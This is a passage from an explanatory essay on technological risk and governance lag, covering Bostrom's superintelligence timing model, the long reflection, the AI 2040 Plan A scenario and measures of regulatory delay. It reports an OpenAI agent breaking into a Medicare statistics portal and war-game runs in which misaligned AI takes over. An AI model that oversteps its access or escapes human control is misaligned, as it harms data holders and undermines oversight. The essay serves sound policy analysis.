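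He also considers tests that a dangerous system would fail more often than a safe one. With such tests, decision-makers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it doesn't. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He notes that even good tests would be useless if the people in charge were unwilling to act on the results.

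### Whose lives count, and who agrees to the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he would expect at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble with their lives. He also doubts that most people would accept a large risk of dying in the next few years for a chance of living to a thousand. He says it would be paternalistic to override their wishes on the grounds that a long life is in their true interest.

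Bostrom acknowledges in his paper that people's stated preferences may differ from the interests he calculates, and that his analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any policy. This answers the charge that he has recommended one. It leaves open who would be entitled to accept the risk for everyone else, a question that the comparison with surgery makes hard to avoid.

The benefits and risks would also fall unevenly. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for speed. This assumes they would receive the treatment. Suppose only a tenth of humanity got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40. The average would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk by Bostrom's test would be about 77%. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years, and for them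 any risk would be a loss. Bostrom recognises some countries and developers might benefit more than others, but he leaves this out of his analysis.

Critics have found a similar difficulty in a footnote where Bostrom writes that p could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The calculation then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. Many people who would consider the gamble would refuse to kill 97% of humanity to benefit the rest, and adding up years of life cannot explain why they treat the two cases differently.

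Future generations have the most to lose, since a failed launch would prevent them from existing. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents. Haggstrom replies that this covers only people alive today, although he and many others also care about those who come later.

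Bostrom said in an online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse its moral standpoint as the whole truth. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, worth working out separately, as his earlier papers did with a standpoint that gave future people enormous weight. He also argued, probably correctly, that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. But someone can care less about future people than present ones and still object strongly to human extinction, and even modest weight on future generations could greatly lengthen the recommended delays.

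The argument for launching superintelligence soon is also less urgent if one expects ordinary medicine to lengthen lives. In one of Bostrom's variations, other medical advances bring death rates down before the launch to the same low level that superintelligence would achieve. For a system with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause in one scenario then lengthens from about six years to eighteen.

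### Is an extra year of science worth the danger?

Governments can choose whether to speed up science through the research they fund, though they cannot set the growth rate of all technology. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the economist Matt Clancy (2023) asks whether they should speed it up. He uses a model to weigh the gains in health and income from scientific progress against the possibility that faster progress, particularly in biology, brings a more dangerous era sooner.

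The result depends on how dangerous that era would be and on how much extinction would matter beyond the deaths it caused. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an extra year of scientific progress saves 2 million lives but also exposes the world to one more year of a new biological danger. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of killing everyone means 800,000 expected deaths, so the extra progress is worth having. At 0.1%, expected deaths rise to 8 million, and the progress does more harm than good. The break-even point is 0.025%. If extinction counts as a hundred times worse than the deaths alone, because of the generations who would never be born, the break-even point falls to 0.00025%.

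That faster science adds a year of danger is a separate assumption. If it also ends the dangerous era a year sooner, the period of danger is no longer than before, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument applies. Clancy takes that possibility seriously, and describes the case for acceleration in Aschenbrenner's earlier work as a wish to reach a safer world quickly, because every year before then carries some risk.

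Clancy also draws a more cautious lesson from the same economics. If people rationally give safety more priority over growth as they become richer, societies that are already rich have reason to shift effort from accelerating growth to safety. He has in mind people who might otherwise work on speeding science up and could pursue other goals instead, which need not mean slowing science down.

### How much management capacity the models require

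In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, an acceleration speeds up the growth of society's capacity to manage technology as much as everything else. A real acceleration is unlikely to be so even. AI that automates research could double the output of laboratories within a few years while courts and safety agencies worked at about the same speed as before. Dangerous technologies would then arrive sooner, but the protections against them would not.

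The version with a planner assumes much more, because somebody has to understand the risks, weigh them against consumption for the whole world and make everyone follow the resulting policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that real policy may fall short, and cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who think that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe even by conventional standards. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a general slowdown would make humanity safer from state risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. The United States grew much richer during the half-century in which Ogburn's injured workers waited for compensation. That wealth helped the country eventually pay for it, but a more dangerous technology might not have allowed such a long delay.

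Bostrom's strategy requires fewer institutions but very good timing. A developer has to recognise when to slow down, hold back for months or years, and resume before the delay does more harm than good. He observes that any lead the front-runner now has is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. Waiting longer than that would require an agreement with competitors or a government able to impose one.

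Clancy's calculation includes society's capacity to manage new technology in its forecast of danger. A country that can detect a new pathogen early and produce vaccines quickly faces a lower risk from the same discovery, so it can justify pushing science faster.

To see how much capacity would be enough, suppose that capacity in the counterexample with fixed safety grows with technology as well as improving with time. With k at 0.5, the chance of survival was 14%. If every doubling of technology's power also raises capacity by about 41%, that chance becomes 26%, which is still worse than the 37% without any technological growth. If every doubling of power doubles capacity, survival is 37% at any speed. Faster progress makes humanity safer only if capacity more than doubles each time, and if it quadruples, the chance of survival reaches 51%. Testing tools and disease surveillance might well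 improve that quickly, but a legislature that meets every two years, like those in Ogburn's account, does not meet more often when industry grows faster.

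## The view that progress should wait for reflection

If courts and legislatures cannot work any faster, people could hold back a new technology until the rules and the knowledge are ready. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought they often have a duty to do so. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he observes that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concern people who are alive at the same time and usually deal with each other directly. Farming and fishing did not seem to do lasting harm to the earth or the sea. When a well-meant act turned out badly decades later, nobody blamed the person who did it.

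Jonas argued that modern technology acts on the whole planet and far into the future. Its effects add up, many of them are irreversible, and each generation starts from conditions that earlier inventions have already altered, so past experience helps less and less. People therefore have a duty to find out what their technology will do, but they are better at making things than at predicting the results. Jonas concluded that not knowing the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint, which he considered "second best" to wisdom. On this view, a company could not defend a new product by saying that nobody had yet found anything wrong with it.

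Jonas gave several versions of the new duty, including "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Under Immanuel Kant's test, a moral rule is acceptable only if everyone could follow it without contradiction. Jonas noticed that a generation could pass this test while enjoying itself at the expense of all later ones, because there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending. He meant the new rule mainly for public policy, but he saw that governments answer only to the living and that the unborn have no lobby. He also admitted to being stuck, because science had weakened people's belief in objective values and he wasn't sure that any ethics could restrain technological power without a sense of the sacred.

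Jonas later added a practical method, the "heuristics of fear", under which people should heed predictions of catastrophe when predictions differ. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, contrasts this with the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves. Jonas expected the uncertainty to remain, and he considered the mere possibility of the worst outcome reason enough to heed the warning. Guillaume sees a political weakness in this ethic because it is unclear how a democracy would put it into practice. The method also doesn't help people choose when both courses could end in catastrophe. For example, a ban on research with dangerous viruses might prevent a laboratory escape but leave the world without a vaccine in a natural pandemic.

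### How much delay is a little safety worth?

Jonas believed that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness outweighed happiness, so his argument doesn't depend on how good the future will be. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, also puts safety before speed, but his argument depends on the number of future lives. With very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happily across the reachable universe, and every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. Bostrom argues that this loss is very small compared with the loss from failure, because galaxies last for billions of years and human decisions could plausibly delay their settlement only by years or decades.

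Suppose that a good future would last T years, each as valuable as the next, and that P is the chance of reaching it. Its expected value is P × T. If people wait d years and thereby raise the chance by one percentage point, the expected value becomes (P + 0.01) × (T − d). Waiting is worthwhile whenever

d < T × 0.01 / (P + 0.01)

If humanity's future could last a billion years, the longest delay worth accepting to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point is ten million years when that chance is already 99%, and almost twenty million when it is 50%. Bostrom's figure for a one-point gain is over ten million years.

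He addresses the argument to standard utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing. They count it as a loss when a happy life never begins, and they care as much about a life a million years from now as about one today. But someone who values each year 1% less than the one before would accept a delay of only one or two years for the same gain in safety. Someone who counts only people already alive may have a reason to hurry, as in Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

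Even a standard utilitarian who favours delay has to assume that it increases safety and that waiting is not itself dangerous. If nuclear arsenals and other existing threats create a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, five to ten years of waiting are enough to cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety. A delay of millions of years makes sense only for a civilisation that is already almost perfectly safe.

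### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill build this condition into their proposal. Humanity would first reach "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. People would then begin the long reflection, a period for working out what is ultimately of value. They would try to fulfil humanity's potential only afterwards, for instance by settling other star systems. Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes a research agenda that allows for tens of thousands of years.

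People would have to settle questions on which thoughtful people still disagree, such as whether a larger population is better than a happier one, how much animals matter, and whether humans should redesign their own nature. The answers could affect everyone who will ever live, and past societies have been confidently wrong about moral questions. If a slave-owning empire of the eighteenth century had fixed its values permanently, slavery might never have ended.

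The proposal would allow science, trade and ordinary politics to continue during the reflection. Ord expects people to carry on with many other projects, and thinks some will take little interest in the philosophy. Humanity would hold back only from momentous, irreversible steps, such as spreading to the stars or handing control to machines with fixed goals. The proposal also does not call for halting technology today, because security comes first and humanity may well need new inventions, such as better vaccines, to achieve it.

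The American economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, rejects the idea, arguing that irreversible change is much more common than its supporters assume. Many people's small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. For example, cities came to depend on cars without anyone deciding that they should, and no mayor could now easily reverse this. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would have to intrude on daily life far more than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called a world government.

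He also expects a long wait to change the people living through it. After many generations in a static world devoted to discussing values, they might come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could block it forever. Conformity is a related danger. A worldwide debate under one authority might well produce agreement without wisdom, since dissenters would have nowhere to go to try something else.

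Defenders can answer that a ban need cover only a few conspicuous steps. It is much easier to stop spacecraft from leaving the solar system than to stop a culture from changing. But then the gradual changes Hanson describes would continue, and people's values could drift during the reflection as they do now. The dispute is partly about values, because Hanson is less troubled than most by a future that abandons what people care about today. MacAskill, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, treats the long reflection as an ideal that is unlikely to be fully achieved. He recommends moving towards it by keeping options open and letting different societies experiment. He also recognises the paradox that people might have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in a set of values.

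Bostrom's arithmetic strengthens the worry that the reflection might never end. Ten thousand years is a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future, so a reflection of that length would be worthwhile even if it made a good outcome only slightly more likely. But the expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance that it never ended would be a hundred times the loss from the delay itself. A reflection that lapsed unless each generation renewed it would be safer in this respect than one that continued until everyone agreed.

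### Stop, slow down or reorder

Critics of caution often fail to distinguish between demands to stop a technology, to slow it down, and to change the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom proposed changing the order in 2002 under the name differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the pace of everything.

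Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twenty-five, and that the hazard rate in between is 2% a year. How well each demand works depends on the kind of defence. Slowing down laboratories would delay a vaccine, but a treaty or a trained inspectorate might take twenty-five years regardless.

| Policy | Years exposed if the defence is a technology | Chance of survival | Years exposed if the defence is an institution | Chance of survival |
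|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 15 | 74% | 15 | 74% |
| Stop all technology for 20 years, then resume | 15 | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Slow all technology to half speed | 30 | 55% | 5 | 90% |
| Reorder, so the defence comes 10 years sooner | 5 | 90% | 5 | 90% |

Slowing all technological progress does harm if the defence against a danger is itself a technology, but it helps if the defence is an institution. This explains much of the disagreement between people who want more speed and people who want more time. A temporary stop is useless if work on the defence stops too. Developing the defence before the dangerous technology helps whether the defence is a technology or an institution, provided someone knows how to do it.

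The researcher Brian Tomasik argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that intellectual work that reduces risk should take priority over work that increases it. He would put more effort into social science, philosophy and institutions for cooperation, and less into advancing technology in general. He asks readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so quickly that they were about to build a human-level AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved, but they would have missed centuries of learning. Faster growth may well make people wiser sooner, but Tomasik asks whether it makes them wiser by the time they reach a given level of power.

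He is unsure whether slowing economic growth would help, because trade and prosperity may encourage peace, and a slump could provoke conflicts that speed up military research. He also warns that if only careful people slowed down, reckless ones would be more likely to build the dangerous technology first. Education has mixed effects too, because it produces engineers as well as philosophers.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more technological proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Inventors would concentrate on things that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as cleaner indoor air, secure software, and tools that help readers judge whether a claim is true. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's worldwide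 surveillance. In a follow-up in January 2025, however, Buterin accepted that such defences might not be ready in time for superintelligent AI, so he discussed a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two.

Any reordering requires people to know beforehand which inventions are protective. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) returns to von Neumann's view that useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate. He points out that an AI that obeyed its user perfectly could do terrible damage on behalf of a doomsday cult. Brain-computer interfaces might help people resist a rogue machine, but criminals might also misuse them. Much safety research has the same problem, because techniques that make an AI system more reliable also make it easier to sell, and the revenue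 pays for more powerful systems.

Nielsen thinks the order of inventions matters. For instance, the danger from long-range missiles depends partly on whether countries develop an effective missile shield before or after they deploy the missiles. But he accepts that there might be no defence against some easily made weapons. The only protection would then be to suppress the branch of science that leads to them, so changing the order of inventions would mean stopping that research altogether.

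### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed current proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, combines all three demands. Published in July 2026, it describes year by year how the world might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* presents its course, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and describes it as the least bad plan the team knows of. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic because it assumes that the government does what they recommend.

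In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban the rapid "intelligence explosions" that recursive self-improvement could set off. Each government regulates its own companies and can inspect the other's data centres. The two countries jointly raise a limit on AI capability. Development stops completely for about six months in 2029, while they set up the inspections, and again in the second half of the 2030s, when AI has reached the level of top human experts. Developers must publish how they train their systems, but customers' conversations stay private. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the new data centres the other has built under it, because the race might otherwise resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

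Most of the economy would speed up under the proposal, although Axios' *First look* summed it up as "slow everything down". In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says economic output might double every year. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and a "citizens' dividend" supports people who have lost theirs. The plan also changes the order of automation. Kokotajlo wishes AI companies would automate their own jobs last, but they are doing the reverse.

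The added decade is mainly for work on alignment. Huge numbers of expert-level AI systems would do this work inside secure data centres while people and other AI systems monitored them. They might eventually replace today's methods with designs that people can understand better or even prove safe. Meanwhile, regulators would gain experience, and other companies and countries would catch up, so nobody would have a monopoly.

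The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that people would also spend the time debating which values AI should have. Around 2040, once they were very certain that AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power, and leave ordinary policy to humans. This resembles a long reflection shortened to about ten years and ending in a hugely important decision.

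Alexander gives several reasons for not taking longer. Arms-control agreements rarely last more than a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The scenario estimates that about 1.5% of existing chips could stay hidden, and that a secret project might use them to reach a dangerous level after more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, small laboratories could eventually train dangerous systems too. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible while everyone waits. Ord and MacAskill can allow centuries for reflection only because they assume that humanity has dealt with such dangers first.

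#### The authors' doubts

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan is adopted. Suppose the risk without the plan is 50%, consistent with his view that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. A 20% chance of adopting the plan would then lower the overall risk to 43%, and a 5% chance only to about 48%.

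Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the first few years, when they have the least experience. The next most likely is that the agreement collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before it approached China. He believes alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he does not expect people to solve it in time.

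The project has also run about ten role-playing exercises in which the two countries start out willing to make such a deal. On average, these went better than about ninety others that started without that willingness. But in about two of the exercises that began with it, the players restricted computing power without requiring companies to reveal what they used it for. Few researchers could work with the AI systems, so alignment made little progress over several years. Then a new administration removed the restrictions, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. These exercises mainly show what the players find plausible, but the failure matches the table above, where a stop achieves nothing if work on the defence also stops.

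Some critics want to go further than Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, who expects people working on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. Soares prefers Plan S, a complete shutdown. In an online discussion, a representative of the AI Futures Project conceded that Plan S "might even be better".

The researcher Tom Davidson worries that if too much computing power builds up, a broken agreement would set off an even faster race. He suggests limiting the number of chips instead and letting algorithms improve. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but observes that governments cannot uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre.

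The most common objection comes from people who do not expect superintelligence soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. Mowshowitz disagrees with him about the technology but accepts that anyone with Lee's expectations should oppose the plan, because it would require large sacrifices to prevent something that was not going to happen soon.

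Whether Kokotajlo prefers slowing or stopping depends largely on how long he thinks governments can keep an agreement. He told 80,000 Hours that he might favour something much closer to Plan S if he were convinced a stable deal could last for decades.

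## Does governance lag behind, and can the lag be measured?

People who want to slow a technology down usually argue that institutions are too far behind it. Ogburn could measure the lag in workers' compensation because he was looking back and had decades of accident records. A lag that hasn't ended is much harder to measure. Several researchers have tried, mostly for AI, and a few recent events have precise dates.

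### Liu's three lags

Shaoshan Liu, who works on robotics and public policy at a research institute in Shenzhen, has proposed a practical scheme. Liu divides governance lag into three delays, each with its own start and finish:

- Observational lag is the time it takes before officials can reliably see where companies are using a technology and how it changes people's work.
- Institutional lag runs from the moment someone verifies such a change until an institution makes a substantive response.
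- Distributive lag runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment until support reaches the workers or regions concerned.

A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, starts a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded support scheme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a government could end its measured lag just by making an announcement.

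Suppose that warehouses begin installing robots in January 2027 and that official figures first show a fall in workers' hours in January 2028. The labour ministry opens a formal review nine months later, and money for retraining reaches the workers in October 2029. The observational lag is 12 months, the institutional lag 9 and the distributive lag 21. Because the institutional and distributive lags both start in January 2028, they overlap, and the total time from the first robot to the first payment is 33 months rather than 42.

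Existing statistics are a poor guide to the observational lag. In 2024 factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, but this figure doesn't show which tasks the robots took over. Employment statistics mostly record whether people have jobs, so they may show no change if robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while the same staff go on packing. Liu therefore wants large users of robots to report regularly on the tasks and working hours affected.

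Liu would also choose the signal for action beforehand. In one example, officials would review a warehouse company if its robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu offers these numbers only as illustrations, but agreeing on thresholds in advance would help with the problem that troubled Ogburn, because nobody would have to judge afterwards when society should have acted.

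Liu has not measured how long any of the three lags lasts in a real industry, and concedes that there is still little direct evidence about robots that run on general AI models.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without its public models' usual safeguards. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It retrieved some non-public data from the Medicare portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

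The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) gives the date the public found out.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
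| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 at most |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

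(EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the prime minister's date for the breach as 18 June, a difference that time zones would explain.)

The Australian government could not have responded for the first 83 of these 97 days because it did not know about the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI wrote to the agency at least 29 days after documenting the incident. The government's own delays were shorter but not trivial. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public, and another eight days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

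The institutional lag is harder to date. The government set up a taskforce, had its agencies carry out a "rapid review", and plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. By Liu's measure, the lag ended within months of the breach if the rapid review counts as a formal regulatory review, but it continues if only a new legal duty counts.

One incident is not enough to show how long such delays usually last, and the incidents with measured delays are probably not typical. OpenAI found this one by searching through billions of past test and training runs. If companies discovered half of all breaches after 80 days and never found the rest, the recorded average would be 80 days, which would badly understate the problem.

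### How late is the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act offers a longer example, with official dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 610 days or 1.67 years later. Entry into force did not mean that companies had to comply, since the Act's rules apply in stages. On 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply, an amendment took effect that postponed them. The current dates are these:

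| Rules | Apply from | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | 2.2 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2.7 |
| Most transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | 3.7 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 5.0 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 5.7 |

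The amendment is narrower than some headlines suggested. It did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. But the postponed rules cover some of the uses that affect people most directly. National Law Review's list includes employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

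According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay arose because the technical standards that companies needed were late, as was other guidance, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The EU passed its law within two years of ChatGPT's release but then fell behind in carrying it out, so legislating faster would have done little to shorten that part of the lag.

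Some high-risk systems will not be covered by the rules even after December 2027. If a company put a model of a system on the market before then, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The amendment that delayed these rules also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

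The figure of five years also depends on counting from ChatGPT's release. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months earlier. Employers and banks were using software to screen applicants and borrowers long before 2022, so for those uses five years is too short. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT under existing privacy law in the spring of 2023, about four months after its release. Depending on the event and response chosen, Europe's lag was four months, five years, or considerably more. Each choice is defensible, which is a good reason to distrust any single number for the lag.

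### Kim's model of the gap

In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), independent researcher Taeyoon Kim tries to quantify the lag using two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. One represents how far the technology has spread, and the other how far institutions cover it. Kim defines the "social burden" as the area between the curves wherever the technology curve is higher. For example, a gap of 0.5 that lasts two years adds one year to the burden.

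Two quantities determine the institution curve. L is the time before rules begin to take hold, which Kim sets at 1.67 years, from ChatGPT to the Act's entry into force. D is the time they take to go from 10% to 90% coverage, which Kim sets at two years, following the Act's original timetable. Kim finds that starting a year earlier reduces the burden by 64.2%, while rolling the rules out in one year instead of two reduces it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that governments should issue preliminary rules or guidelines early rather than wait for a perfect law.

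This looks like a discovery about regulation, but most of it follows from one line of the model, which fixes the point at which institutions reach half coverage:

midpoint = L + D/2

A year off L moves the midpoint forward by a full year, and a year off D moves it by only half a year. When one complete S-curve of this type stays above another, the area between them is simply the distance between their midpoints. Kim puts the midpoint of the technology curve one year after ChatGPT, so subtraction is enough to get close to the published results:

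| Policy | Institution midpoint (years after ChatGPT) | Distance from technology midpoint | Reduction in burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original timetable | 2.67 | 1.67 | |
| Start one year earlier | 1.67 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Roll out in one year | 2.17 | 1.17 | 30% |

The remaining differences arise mainly because Kim's curves begin at year zero and cross near the top. Kim openly derives the two-to-one sensitivity before running the simulation. The simulation uses the same formula, so it cannot confirm the result. The model also leaves out the Collingridge dilemma, since it includes no penalty for a bad early rule.

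The technology curve is harder to defend. Kim bases its steepness on the computing power used to train AI, which doubles about every six months in Kim's model, and assumes that this growth translates directly into social impact. Kim calls this a scenario of maximum pressure. The curve implies that AI had completed 20% of its spread on the day ChatGPT came out and 90% by mid-2025. This is hard to reconcile with evidence that people and companies adopt AI slowly.

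The result depends heavily on the assumption that the technology reached its halfway point one year after ChatGPT, and Kim gives no data for that figure. If it took four years instead, and nothing else changed, the Act's original timetable would have kept institutions ahead almost throughout, and the burden would nearly vanish.

If one accepts the rest of the model, the equations can still show the effect of a change in timetable. Moving the high-risk rules to December 2027 lengthens D from two years to about 3.3, which raises the burden by about 45%. This probably overstates the effect, because it treats the whole Act as if it ran on the schedule of its slowest major part. Kim describes the published percentages as illustrations of a structure, not predictions, and suggests calibrating the model with data on how the internet and mobile phones spread. Until someone does, the model is mainly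 a clear statement of what a measurement would have to include.

### Incidents, disclosure and new laws

Other researchers count things that seem likely to rise or fall with the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says that efforts to make AI responsible are not keeping pace with its deployment. Its evidence includes the following:

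| Indicator | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 233 in 2024 | 362 |
| AI developers' average transparency score, out of 100 | 58 in 2024 | 40 |
| Organisations that rate their own response to AI incidents as "excellent" | 28% in 2024 | 18% |
| AI-related laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 |

Recorded AI incidents rose by 55% in a year, but the count depends heavily on who compiles it. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes the records more reliable but slower to appear. The editors also rely disproportionately on English-language media. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that searches news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts are rising sharply, so the increase is probably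 not just a product of one counting method.

More incidents do not necessarily mean that society is managing AI worse. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% increase would mean that incidents per use had fallen by about 22%. Better reporting could also raise the count, and would be a sign that society was becoming more able to manage AI. The figures also arrive late, since nobody could have added the Medicare breach to the total for June until September.

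A survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey avoids some of these problems by asking organisations directly. The share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Organisations also became less satisfied with how they handled incidents. Satisfaction comes closer to measuring management capacity than an incident count does, but it is self-reported and may have fallen because expectations rose.

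The fall in transparency matters for observational lag because regulators and researchers learn much of what they know about AI models from the developers. The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40. Part of the drop may reflect changes in the questions and in the companies assessed, so it doesn't establish that developers gave up almost all of the previous year's progress. But developers' choice of which test results to publish also suggests limited transparency. Nearly all leading developers report their models' scores on standard tests of ability, but only one of the seven models that Stanford HAI compared had reported results on more than two of the standard tests for safety and related qualities.

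Counting laws is even less informative. State legislatures in the United States are clearly paying attention to AI, but the count does not show whether the laws work, or even whether they restrict anything. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Stanford HAI names among the prominent state laws of 2025, protects people's right to use computing resources for AI without undue government restriction. The EU AI Act is one law, though it applies in 27 countries. Stanford HAI itself warns that volume does not measure significance. And if general law already covers most of what AI does, as Dickinson argues, a state with no AI laws might not be behind.

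### How fast is the technology moving?

For AI, the speed of the technology is easier to measure than the response to it. The evaluator METR uses a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR update, 20 November 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

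A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The EU postponed its rules on hiring and credit by sixteen months, and if the doubling continued at that rate, the horizon would grow more than twentyfold during the delay. The rules might still suit the AI systems of December 2027, since a requirement to test a hiring tool for bias does not depend on the length of the tasks the tool can perform. But the systems will keep changing while people write the technical standards for them.

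The doubling time seems fairly solid, but the horizons themselves are much less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong blog post, reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore safer to cite than an exact horizon of 27 hours.

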